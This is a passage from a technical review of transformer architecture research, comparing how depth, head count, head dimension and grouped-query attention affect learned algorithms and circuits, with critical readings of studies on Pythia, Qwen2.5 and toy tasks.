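Whether a network needs depth depends on the training data. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, showed this for a simplified linear attention network. If the x's have the same covariance in every prompt, the network can store the inverse of that covariance in its weights. Given enough examples, it then solves the task in a single step, and further layers add nothing, but its error rises if the covariance changes at test time. If the covariance points in new directions in each prompt, no stored matrix works for all of them, and additional layers help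 however many examples there are. Fu and colleagues' harder test varied the directions in this way, so it is a better test of the algorithm than one with fixed stretched directions.

With changing directions, Bordelon and colleagues' network learns plain gradient descent, one step per layer. This doesn't contradict the evidence for GD++, because their simplified network updates only the y's, not the x's, and so cannot implement GD++. Adding layers therefore reduces the loss slowly. When the stretches follow a power law, the part of the loss due to limited depth falls with the number of layers L as L^(−β), where β depends on the data. If β = 1, halving that part takes twice as many layers.

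Limited width adds a separate term to the loss, so adding only layers or only width eventually stops helping. The best depth for a given amount of compute grows as a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on how quickly the stretches fall off. Depth also helped when Bordelon and colleagues trained softmax networks on this task.

### Softmax networks stop short of both algorithms

Most of the exact constructions use linear attention, while language models normally use softmax. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first the error fell faster with depth than under gradient descent, in line with Fu and colleagues' results. Then the gains shrank, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The deepest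 networks had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent, given enough steps, reached an error almost a million times smaller, close to the limit of the number format.

Neither algorithm predicts a plateau at 10⁻⁸. Liu and colleagues trace part of it to multiplication, which both algorithms need at every step. They prove that a single softmax attention layer with one head can't square its inputs exactly. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and to apply linear maps with an error of about 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers had an error of about 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. More heads, wider attention and wider feed-forward networks helped little. Linear attention multiplies its inputs directly and doesn't have this problem.

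Training also limits accuracy, even in architectures that can express gradient descent exactly. Standard training got their errors down to only about 10⁻⁵, mainly because of random variation between batches of training data. By reducing this noise, Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer linear attention network to perform one gradient step almost exactly. Applying such a network repeatedly brought the error down to about 10⁻¹³. But they trained it on the individual step, and have not shown that a network trained only on the final answer would learn the same thing.

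They also tested a 12-layer softmax network on problems whose answers, y, were ten times larger than in training. For a fixed number of steps, the predictions of both gradient descent and Newton's method scale linearly with y, so the squared error should have grown 100 times larger. The network's error grew by a factor of about 10⁸. Such a network may approach the solution at a second-order rate within the range it was trained on, but it isn't running either algorithm in a form that works for regression in general.

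## Sparse attention patterns: width as more chances to find a circuit

In several experiments above, the network had room for a circuit but did not learn it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They argue that the hard part of many tasks is learning which few earlier positions to attend to (a sparse attention pattern), and that whether a training run learns this in time is partly luck. On this account, a wider network does better because it has more attention heads and so more chances to find the pattern.

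Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether models from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, could complete a repeated string. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly in each model that learned it. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance, so it had lacked little apart from the right attention patterns. But larger Pythia models have more layers as well as more heads, so these results can't separate the effect of more heads from that of more layers.

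### What independent searches would predict

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head "independently searches over possible patterns". If each one finds the right pattern with probability p, all H heads miss it with probability (1 − p)^H, so

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^H

For p = 0.1 this gives:

| Heads | Chance that at least one finds the pattern (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 34 |
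| 8 | 57 |
| 16 | 81 |

The share of successful runs should rise gradually with the number of heads and then level off. Heads and seeds should also be interchangeable, so one network with eight heads should be as likely to succeed as at least one of eight networks with one head each.

Narrow networks may instead fail because they lack the capacity to represent the solution. Nearly every seed should then fail below some size and succeed above it, so retrying a network below that size with new seeds should not help. If the heads are too small to tell positions apart, increasing the head dimension should help more than adding heads. If the attention layer as a whole is too small, either change should help.

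The formula assumes that the heads are independent, which is doubtful. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and learn from the same errors, so what one head learns changes what is left for the others to learn. Baherwani and colleagues do not test the formula. They test only whether more heads help, and they measure this by the final loss, not by how many runs succeed.

### Two tasks with a known attention pattern

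In the linear map task, the network maps 16 random input bits to 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, and the network has to learn which three. These stay fixed throughout a training run. Baherwani and colleagues used a one-layer network with a width of 128 and eight heads. Its loss fell in sudden steps as it learned one output bit after another. In one step, two heads that had been attending almost evenly to all positions shifted at the same time to the correct positions for a single output bit.

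In the cellular automata task, a lookup table determines the colour of each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row before. The main version has 256 tables and uses one per sequence, so the network has to attend to the right three cells and work out from earlier rows which table applies. One layer isn't enough for this, so Baherwani and colleagues used four.

To check that attention was the bottleneck, the researchers raised the attention scores of the right positions during training. The network then learned the linear map almost immediately. With 512 cells per row, the automata networks made no progress in 10,000 steps without this change, but began to improve after about 100 steps with it.

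Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, had introduced this kind of intervention in a one-layer, one-head network that learned to add neighbouring numbers. They also retrained networks with some parts already set to their final values. Supplying the final attention weights and embeddings removed the long initial plateau in the loss, but supplying the final feed-forward network did not.

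The linear map doesn't fit the formula well, because it requires a network to find 16 patterns instead of one. If the network had an independent 81% chance of finding each pattern, it would find all 16 in only 4% of runs.

### More heads or larger heads?

Baherwani and colleagues first varied the number of heads at head dimensions of 4, 8 and 16. More heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. On the automata task, a larger head dimension also helped at a fixed number of heads, perhaps because each head has to carry information about the lookup table. However, each added head widened the residual stream.

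Baherwani and colleagues then fixed the width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads, so the head dimension ranged from 128 down to 1 while the parameter count stayed the same. A network with 128 heads of dimension 1 still learned the linear map quickly, but on the automata task the same division made learning much slower and the final loss slightly higher. They conclude that many small heads work best, provided that each is large enough for the task.

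The linear map result rules out a simple shortage of parameters, but it doesn't show that the heads are separate attempts at the same pattern. A head of dimension 1 multiplies one query number by one key number. If the keys depend only on position, the head can only rank the 16 input positions in one order or the reverse, so it can single out at most two of them. A network of such heads has to use different heads for different positions. More heads may therefore help by letting the layer use more patterns at once, which is a form of capacity.

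Language models don't show a general advantage for many small heads. *SAS* (2025) varied the number of heads from 1 to 96 in a model of width 768. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12 heads of dimension 64, then rose as the heads became smaller.

Larger heads can be better for finding information in long texts. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters and kept the total size of the attention layers fixed. The table covers the layers that can attend to the whole text. A retrieval head is one that attends to the requested information and copies it often enough to pass a set threshold.

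| Head dimension | Heads | Average retrieval score (0–100) | Retrieval heads | Share of heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 31 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 256 | 48 | 35 | 8.3 | 17 |
| 512 | 24 | 41 | 6.3 | 26 |

These scores are averages over three runs, which varied widely. In models with 3 billion parameters, with one run each, the score rose from 36 at the smallest head dimension to 51 at the largest.

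If each head had the same chance p of becoming a retrieval head regardless of its dimension, four times as many heads should have produced about four times as many retrieval heads. The number hardly changed, so p must depend strongly on head dimension. The size of the queries and keys mattered more than the size of the values. The smaller model scored 38 with 512-dimensional queries and keys and 128-dimensional values, but 31 with those sizes reversed. This suggests that small heads had trouble picking out the right positions.

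The difference between the tasks may explain why the linear map gives the opposite result. The linear map's relevant positions are always the same, and there are only 16 to choose from, while a retrieval head has to find matching content among thousands of tokens. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that content-dependent patterns may behave differently from the fixed ones they studied.

### Why an ordinary width sweep cannot decide

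Widening a transformer usually changes several things at once. The table shows how different ways of doubling a layer's size or number of heads affect one layer with a width of 128.

| Change | Width | Heads | Head dimension | FFN width | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 8 | 16 | 512 | 197,000 |
| Double width, keep head dimension | 256 | 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 786,000 |
| Double width, keep number of heads | 256 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | 786,000 |
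| Double heads within the same width | 128 | 16 | 8 | 512 | 197,000 |
| Double only the heads | 128 | 16 | 16 | 512 | 262,000 |
| Double only the head dimension | 128 | 8 | 32 | 512 | 262,000 |

Doubling the width also doubles the FFN width and quadruples the number of weights, so both accounts predict an improvement. Narrowing a network has a similar problem, because eight heads sharing a width of 16 get only two dimensions each. Splitting a fixed width among more heads keeps the width constant but makes each head smaller, which could hide a benefit from having more heads.

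The last two rows make a much better comparison. The heads' combined size doesn't have to equal the width of the residual stream, so an experimenter can change either the number of heads or their dimension and hold everything else fixed. Doubling either one adds the same number of weights. If p = 0.1 and a head dimension of 16 is already enough, doubling the number of heads should raise the success rate from 57% to 81%, while doubling the head dimension should not change it. If total attention capacity is the limit, both should help. A full grid of head counts and head dimensions would show where each account applies.

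Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, ran such a grid on small linear-attention networks that had to recall pairs from the prompt, with one to eight heads, head dimensions from 8 to 64 and three seeds. Each head stores what it has read in a square table, so the total memory is the number of heads times the square of the head dimension. This total explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, while the number of heads alone explained about 20%. For a given amount of memory, more heads helped in only half of the comparisons.

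Qiao also tested a rule with the same form as the search formula, in which the network fails only if every head fails. With one head, one type of network had an error of 0.403. Eight independent heads should have reduced this to 0.403⁸, or about 0.0007, but the measured error was 0.246, which shows that the assumption of independence can be far off. The results don't refute the claim that extra heads make a pattern easier to find, because they concern recall in networks that have finished training, and parameter counts still differed across the grid.

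### Is learning a pattern like a random search?

Before the idea that width provides parallel searches was applied to attention, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) used it in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* to explain how feed-forward networks learn the parity of a few bits. Each output of the linear map requires this same calculation. The researchers trained 50 networks for each combination of width and dataset size. They found that wider networks could learn from fewer examples, and attributed this to a better chance that some neurons start with favourable weights.

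In experiments on parity tasks, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that greater width mainly made very slow runs less common. The experiments used 1,000 runs per setting and widths of up to three million neurons. They did not show the speed-ups expected if every neuron were an independent random search, in which case a network a thousand times wider should learn about a thousand times faster.

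Attention heads don't seem to find the right positions by chance either. In Gopalani and Hu's network, attention to the right positions grew steadily while the loss was still almost flat. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this slow phase for a simplified model. Attention starts out spread evenly over all T positions, so the relevant one contributes only 1/T of the result and provides a weak training signal. As attention to it grows, the signal gets stronger, which speeds up learning. The time this takes is roughly proportional to T × √d, where d is the dimension of the inputs.

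On this theory, a run that has not found the pattern after 10,000 steps may just need more training. Adding heads does not necessarily speed up learning. Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of layers and heads in small transformers and found that larger networks learned somewhat more slowly, although they had not tuned the learning rate for each size. Chance still plays a part, since Baherwani and colleagues' runs with different seeds learned at different times and in different orders. But the success rate at each width will also depend on when the experimenter stops training.

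### Deeper networks did worse

Depth had opposite effects on the two tasks. With the width fixed at 128 and eight heads per layer, a one-layer network reliably solved the linear map. Adding layers either made no difference or greatly hurt performance, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. On an automata task with 64 lookup tables, each added layer improved the result. Added layers gave no such benefit with a single table, where the network doesn't have to work out which table applies.

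Baherwani and colleagues suggest that stacking attention layers makes it harder to express a single sparse pattern directly. But a deep network can express anything a one-layer network can, because its other layers can be set to contribute almost nothing, so the difficulty must be in training. It may arise because later heads read positions that earlier layers have already mixed together. The learning rate may also matter, since Sesodia and colleagues' 32-layer networks failed at one rate and mostly succeeded at a lower one.

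The simplest version of the search account doesn't explain why extra heads help within a layer but not across layers. Under that account, a 12-layer network should have many more chances to find the pattern, because it has 96 heads instead of eight.

### Reporting success as a share of seeds

If each run either finds the pattern or misses it, the average loss may not match the loss of any single run. On the linear map, an average loss halfway between the initial plateau and the minimum could mean that every run learned eight of the 16 output bits, or that half the runs learned all 16 and the others none. The search account is about how often runs succeed, so a test of it has to count the successful runs.

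A single run at each size can also create a false threshold. Suppose the search formula holds with p = 0.1 and an experimenter trains one network each with 1, 4, 8 and 16 heads. The experimenter has a 62% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes from there on. This would look like a minimum number of heads, which could be 4, 8 or 16 depending on chance.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, avoided this problem by training 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40 digits. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%. At many sizes the results formed two groups, networks that had learned to handle longer numbers and networks that had not. The successful group appeared suddenly once networks had at least two heads per layer or, in a separate sweep, three layers. Its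 share then grew gradually, and success became the most common result only at larger sizes.

Both accounts therefore seem to describe part of the process. No seed succeeds below a minimum size, and above it the chance of success rises with size. But Zhao and colleagues widened their networks by adding 64-dimensional heads, which also widened the residual stream, so the rising success rate could come from more chances to find the circuit or from more capacity. On a counting task, they found that wider networks did worse on average over a range of widths. The successful runs did not get worse, so a smaller share of runs must have succeeded even though the networks had more heads.

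Estimating these shares takes many seeds. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) calculates that after five runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 37%, at 90% confidence. By the same calculation, if all three of Baherwani and colleagues' 12-layer networks failed on the linear map, up to 54% of such networks might still succeed. Distinguishing the predicted success rates of 57% for 8 heads and 81% for 16 heads would take roughly 55 seeds per head count, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Baherwani and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used in their comparisons of head count and head dimension.

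## Grouped-query attention: comparing circuits across model families

Many recent language models save memory by letting several attention heads share their keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports that this also makes circuits much easier to find, because a few heads do work that is spread across dozens in models without this sharing. The evidence comes from two public model families that also differ in many other ways.

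### Fewer keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but the heads in a group share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Multi-query attention has a single key-value head for the whole layer. For a layer with 28 heads, the counts are:

| Variant | Query projections | Key projections | Value projections | Attention weights per layer |
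|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 28 | 28 | 28 | 4d² |
| Grouped-query, four groups | 28 | 4 | 4 | 2.29d² |
| Multi-query | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2.07d² |

The last column is 2d² × (1 + g/h), where h is the number of query heads and g the number of key-value heads. While generating text, a model must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Using four groups cuts the memory needed for them to a seventh.

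### What sharing should do to a circuit

Sharing keys and values across heads shouldn't change how many layers a circuit needs. An induction head still needs an earlier layer to put the previous token into the key. Heads in the same group can still do different jobs, because each has its own query and output weights.

The effect on the number of heads is harder to predict. If one key projection represents the previous token, every head in its group can use it, so induction heads might cluster in one group. But a shared key might also hold several kinds of information, with each query using only part of it, so the heads in a group could do unrelated things.

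*TransMLA* (2025) starts from the fact that multi-head attention can represent anything that grouped-query attention can. Giving each query head its own copy of the shared key and value leaves the computation unchanged. So if circuits really are smaller in grouped-query models, training must favour smaller circuits there, since a multi-head network can represent them too.

Nobody seems to have predicted smaller circuits in advance. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) says that grouped-query attention simplifies the analysis of heads, but only because there are fewer keys and values to examine. Venkatesh's explanation is that one key-value head mediates the output of every query head in its group, so removing it disrupts them all.

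### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which use grouped-query attention. The three tasks were:

- **Indirect object identification.** The model completes "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". The score is the logit difference, which is how much higher the model's raw score is for the right name than for the wrong one.
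- **Induction**, on random token sequences.
- **Factual recall**, such as completing "The capital of France is".

The two measures of concentration were the damage from removing the most important head and the number of heads that had to be removed, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of the performance. The table shows the second measure. For factual recall, Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it recalled correctly and then on the facts that all three models in its family recalled correctly.

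| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The difference is very large for shared facts but modest for indirect objects, where Pythia needs only two to five removals. The indirect object test also starts from a weak baseline. Pythia-1.4B's average logit difference was 0.41, meaning it gave the right name about 1.5 times the probability of the wrong one. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) used other prompts and measured a difference of 4.0 in Pythia 1B, or about 55 times the probability. When the logit difference is small, a small disturbance can remove most of it.

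Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, which is also odd, because all ten of Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models of that size learned to complete repeated strings. Venkatesh's counts for the larger Pythia models are hard to reconcile with the three to six heads that Xu had found necessary for induction in other models, including Pythia 1B. Xu chose heads by their attention pattern and measured accuracy, while Venkatesh measured loss, so the size of a circuit evidently depends a lot on the method.

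The other main claim was about stability. In Qwen2.5, the same head mattered most on both sets of facts. In Pythia-1.4B, the most important head moved from layer 12 to layer 23, and in Pythia-6.9B it moved from layer 4 to layer 16. But the two sets of facts overlapped much more for Qwen2.5. The shared facts made up 70% of those Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly and only 24% of those Pythia-6.9B answered correctly, because the smallest Pythia model answered so few correctly. For Pythia-160M, the overlap was 92%, and its count was the same on both sets. A fair test of stability would use sets of facts that overlap equally in both families.

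### What counts as one head

The counts in the table don't measure the same thing in the two families. Venkatesh notes that removing a key-value head also removes all the query heads that depend on it. Each removal takes out six or seven query heads in these Qwen2.5 models, but only one in Pythia.

This could account for the whole difference on induction. If the six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B hit six different key-value heads, they disabled 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. For the largest models, the figures would be 42 and 28. Measured as a share of independent units, the Qwen2.5-1.5B circuit is less concentrated, at six of 56 key-value heads (11%) compared with 22 of 384 heads (6%) in Pythia-1.4B. The factual recall result still holds after this correction, since one of 56 (2%) is far less than 50 of 384 (13%).

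To check the apparent bottleneck in Qwen2.5 without any training, an experimenter could give every query head its own copy of the shared keys and values, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and then remove the heads one by one. If it now takes six or seven removals to cause the damage that one caused before, the bottleneck came from counting heads that share keys and values as a single unit. The reverse check would be to remove Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven from the same layer.

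### The jump to the first layer

Within Qwen2.5, the factual recall circuit changed abruptly with size. In the 0.5B model, the most important head was in layer 4 (counting from 0), and disabling attention in layer 0 reduced accuracy by only 36%. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head was in layer 0, and the same intervention reduced accuracy by 97% and 93%. The main head for indirect objects also moved, from layer 23 (the last layer) in the smallest model to layer 0 in the two larger ones. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition.

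Three sizes are too few to show whether the change is sudden. It is also unclear whether the circuit became more concentrated or only moved, because the paper gives the number of removals needed in the 0.5B model as eight in the text and one in the table. Grouping can't easily explain the move, since the 0.5B model has seven query heads per key-value head, the 1.5B model has six and the 7B model has seven.

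A bottleneck in layer 0 may not be a circuit for the task. Heads in that layer process the raw tokens, and much of the later computation may depend on their output. Xu tested this with a task that involves continuing ordered sequences, such as days of the week. In OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removing the five layer-0 heads that looked most relevant lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points. But removing five other layer-0 heads chosen at random lowered it by 58 points on average. OLMo 1B uses multi-head attention, so this kind of fragility doesn't require shared keys and values.

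Venkatesh's control for indirect objects was to remove a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. For factual recall, removals in other layers of the 1.5B model improved accuracy. These controls show that layer 0 is special, but not that its role is specific to the task. Removing the other key-value heads in layer 0, or testing whether the same removal ruins ordinary text prediction, would be more informative.

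### What else differs between the families

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describe how the two model families were built. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) tests a compression method on both families and adds some details of their layers.

| Feature | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | the Pile, a collection of English text | filtered multilingual text with extra maths, code and synthetic data |
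| Amount of training | 300 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
| Tokenizer | trained on the Pile | Qwen's own, with 151,643 regular tokens |
| Position encoding | rotary, on part of each query and key | rotary |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward network | standard, in parallel with attention | SwiGLU (a gated design), after attention |
| Input and output token tables | separate | shared in the 0.5B and 1.5B models, separate in the 7B |
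| Layers, by increasing size | 12, 24, 32 | 24, 28, 28 |
| Query heads per layer | 12, 16, 32 | 14, 12, 28 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 12, 16, 32 | 2, 2, 4 |

Any of these differences could affect a circuit. Qwen2.5 trained on 60 times as many tokens as Pythia, so its circuits had far more training in which to change. For factual recall, Venkatesh also prompted Pythia with plain sentences but Qwen2.5 with a question-and-answer format.

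The order of attention and the feed-forward network could also explain the bottleneck in layer 0. In Qwen2.5, the first feed-forward network uses the output of the first attention layer, so removing attention there also disrupts everything that network computes. In Pythia, both receive the same input in parallel, so removing attention doesn't affect the first feed-forward network. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the layer-0 result about as well as grouped-query attention does.

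Venkatesh concedes that the study can't fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training, and that doing so would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention, but still considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. That explanation would be more convincing if circuits varied little between models that all use multi-head attention.

### How much circuits vary anyway

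Within one family, the general method tends to stay the same while the details change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else. For the task of identifying indirect objects, the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes, even when different heads carried it out. But larger models generally had larger circuits, and a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably during training while its algorithm stayed the same. Circuit size, which Venkatesh's comparison depends on, is therefore one of a circuit's less stable properties.

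Even the type of head a model relies on can differ between families. Xu applied the same tests to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. All three use multi-head attention. In the tests on indirect objects, removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but slightly improved OLMo's. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the person giving the object, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the recipient.

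Concentration varied just as much. One of Xu's tasks was to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. All three models got 99.6% right. Removing the five most relevant heads lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, five in OLMoE and one in OLMo. Anyone comparing only Pythia and OLMo on this task would conclude that Pythia's circuits are highly concentrated, but Venkatesh found the opposite when comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5.

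The location of a circuit can differ even between training runs of the same design. In one of Xu's six 51-million-parameter models, four heads in layer 0 were almost entirely responsible for retrieving a code word from earlier in the text, and disabling every head in the last two layers had little effect. Another model, which differed only in its seed, relied on heads in the last two layers as well as layer 0. Since Venkatesh tested only one trained model at each size, the move to layer 0 within Qwen2.5 could be due to chance.

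### An experiment that would isolate attention

To isolate the effect of sharing, an experimenter would train models with the same data, depth, width and seeds, and change only the number of key-value heads. The models would then differ in parameter count. In a network shaped like Pythia-1.4B, with a width of 2,048, 16 heads per layer and an FFN width of 8,192, going from 16 key-value heads to two removes about 15% of the weights in each layer. Widening the FFN to 9,984 would restore the original parameter count.

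The experiment needs one version that leaves out the parameters saved by grouped-query attention and another that spends them on a wider FFN. If circuits shrink only in the first, the cause may be a lack of capacity. If they shrink only in the second, the feed-forward networks may have taken over work from attention, which is plausible for factual recall. If they shrink in both, and by more than they vary between seeds, sharing keys and values is the likely cause. The experimenter should also count query heads the same way in every model.

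Other ways to restore the parameters are worse for studying circuits. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) lists several that developers have used, including extra layers and extra query heads. More layers would change the depth, and more query heads would change the number of units that can form a circuit. Even a wider FFN is a substantial change. In one comparison from *Multi-matrix Factorization Attention* (2024), the FFN width rose from 6,008 with multi-head attention to 7,304 with multi-query attention.

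Models with the restored parameters already exist. In *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2.9 billion parameters on the same 98 billion tokens, adjusting the FFN width to keep the totals equal. Average perplexity over seven datasets was 13.86 with multi-head attention, 14.14 with grouped-query attention and 14.31 with multi-query attention. On held-out text from the training source, multi-head and grouped-query attention both had a perplexity of about 9.43. The study compares performance and speed rather than circuits, but the weights are public, so other researchers could repeat Venkatesh's removals on them. They would still need the version without the extra parameters, and several seeds of each model.

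A study of a related design shows why the matched multi-head model matters. In multi-head latent attention, a layer computes the keys and values of all its heads from one compressed vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this kind in *Through the Bottleneck* and found all five of its induction heads in layer 12. Earlier work on multi-head models had found induction heads spread over several layers, so they suggest that the shared vector forces the heads into the same layer. But they trained only one model, with no multi-head version for comparison. In an ordinary multi-head model of similar size, Xu also found four of the five induction heads in one layer.

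Converting a trained model would take less compute than training two. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) describes a way to turn a multi-head model into a grouped-query one. It groups heads with similar keys or values and rotates their weights to make them more alike, without changing what the model computes. Further training then gradually replaces the separate projections with shared ones. The two models would have the same original training, depth and width, but a fair comparison would also require giving the multi-head model the same amount of further training. However, the converted model starts with circuits that formed under multi-head attention, and the method merges heads that were already similar. The comparison would therefore show whether existing circuits survive sharing, but a model trained with shared keys and values from the start may learn different circuits.

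## Depth under a fixed parameter budget in language models

Most of the tasks above take a known number of steps. Nobody knows how many steps ordinary text takes, but understanding a sentence seems to take several, since words combine into phrases and phrases into longer ones. If each layer can build only on what earlier layers computed, a deeper language model should be able to combine more intermediate results. It should then be better at handling new combinations of familiar words and structures, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation.

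On a rival account, the later layers of a language model mostly refine a prediction that the earlier layers have formed. Extra layers would then make predictions slightly more accurate in general, without particularly helping composition. Training models of different depths should help decide between the two accounts, but adding layers also changes a model's size, the compute it needs and the training settings that suit it.

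### What the later layers contribute

Most of the evidence for the refinement account comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). The researchers gave school maths problems to Llama 3.1 70B and skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers contributed much more than skipping one in the second half did, although skipping a second-half layer still affected the prediction of the next token. When they skipped second-half layers only at earlier positions, predictions at later positions hardly changed. These layers therefore don't seem to produce intermediate results that the model reuses.

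The models didn't use more depth for harder questions either. Csordás and colleagues calculated an average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affected later computation. It didn't rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a maths problem, though they used only 20 examples at each level. Transformers can learn to use depth for multi-step problems. Small transformers that the same researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more of their layers for deeper calculations, and Yao and colleagues' network made its hops in successive layers. Pretraining on ordinary text apparently doesn't produce this behaviour. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied similar methods and found underused layers across model sizes, training methods and tasks.

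Skipping a layer in a trained model is a component ablation, so these results don't show that a shallower model would do just as well. In a regression across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues also found that depth predicted benchmark scores after controlling for width and FFN width. But with both widths fixed, every extra layer adds parameters, so the regression can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

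Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, derive a more exact prediction from a version of the refinement account. If all L layers make similar estimates with independent errors, averaging them shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/L. They fitted about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study and found that this part fell as 1/L^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent.

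This predicts smooth, diminishing returns with no threshold. However, a threshold that affected only a few tokens would hardly show in the average loss. Other mechanisms can produce the same curve. In Liu and colleagues' toy experiments, networks that approximated a smooth process in small steps had an exponent near 1 early in training and near 3 once training converged.

The averaging account is also compatible with circuits. When Liu and colleagues patched a Pythia model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", they found two separate groups of layers that mattered. They interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting "Seattle". Extra layers could enlarge both groups and reduce their errors without adding a third step.

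### What to hold equal

By the formula 12Ld², a two-layer network with a width of 128 and an FFN width of 512 has 393,216 weights in its layers. An experimenter can add layers without changing this total by reducing both widths or only the FFN width.

| Layers | Width, if everything shrinks | FFN width, if everything shrinks | FFN width, if width stays at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 512 | 512 |
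| 3 | 105 | 418 | 256 |
| 4 | 91 | 362 | 128 |
| 5 | 81 | 324 | 51 |
| 6 | 74 | 296 | 0 |

Going from two layers to six reduces the width to about 74, so each position can hold 42% fewer numbers. With four heads, the head dimension falls from 32 to about 18. Keeping the width at 128 avoids this, but at six layers the attention matrices use up the entire budget and leave nothing for the FFN. (Holding the FFN constant while the width varies causes a similar problem, because the ratio between the two changes.)

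Researchers can hold several things equal, and each choice answers a different question:

| Held equal | What else changes with depth | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Width | parameters and compute increase | Does adding layers help, along with the parameters they bring? |
| Parameters | the residual stream or the FFN gets narrower | What is the best shape for a model of a given size? |
| Training compute | the model gets narrower or sees less text | What is the best shape for a given training cost? |
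| Training tokens | at equal width, deeper models see fewer tokens per parameter | Which model learns most from the same text? |

A comparison can combine the last condition with either of the first two. If the number of training tokens instead rises with the parameter count, deeper models in an equal-width comparison get more data as well as more parameters.

To test a depth threshold, an experimenter would start by comparing networks of equal width, so that a difference in width can't explain a failure. If the deeper network succeeds where the shallower one fails, a second comparison at equal parameters can check whether the extra weights were responsible. An equal-parameter comparison alone is hard to interpret when performance doesn't change. In *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025), networks with 100,000 parameters had similar losses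 and accuracy on graph problems whether they had one layer of width 125 or ten of width 40. Depth may not have mattered for these problems, or its benefit may have cancelled out the harm from reduced width.

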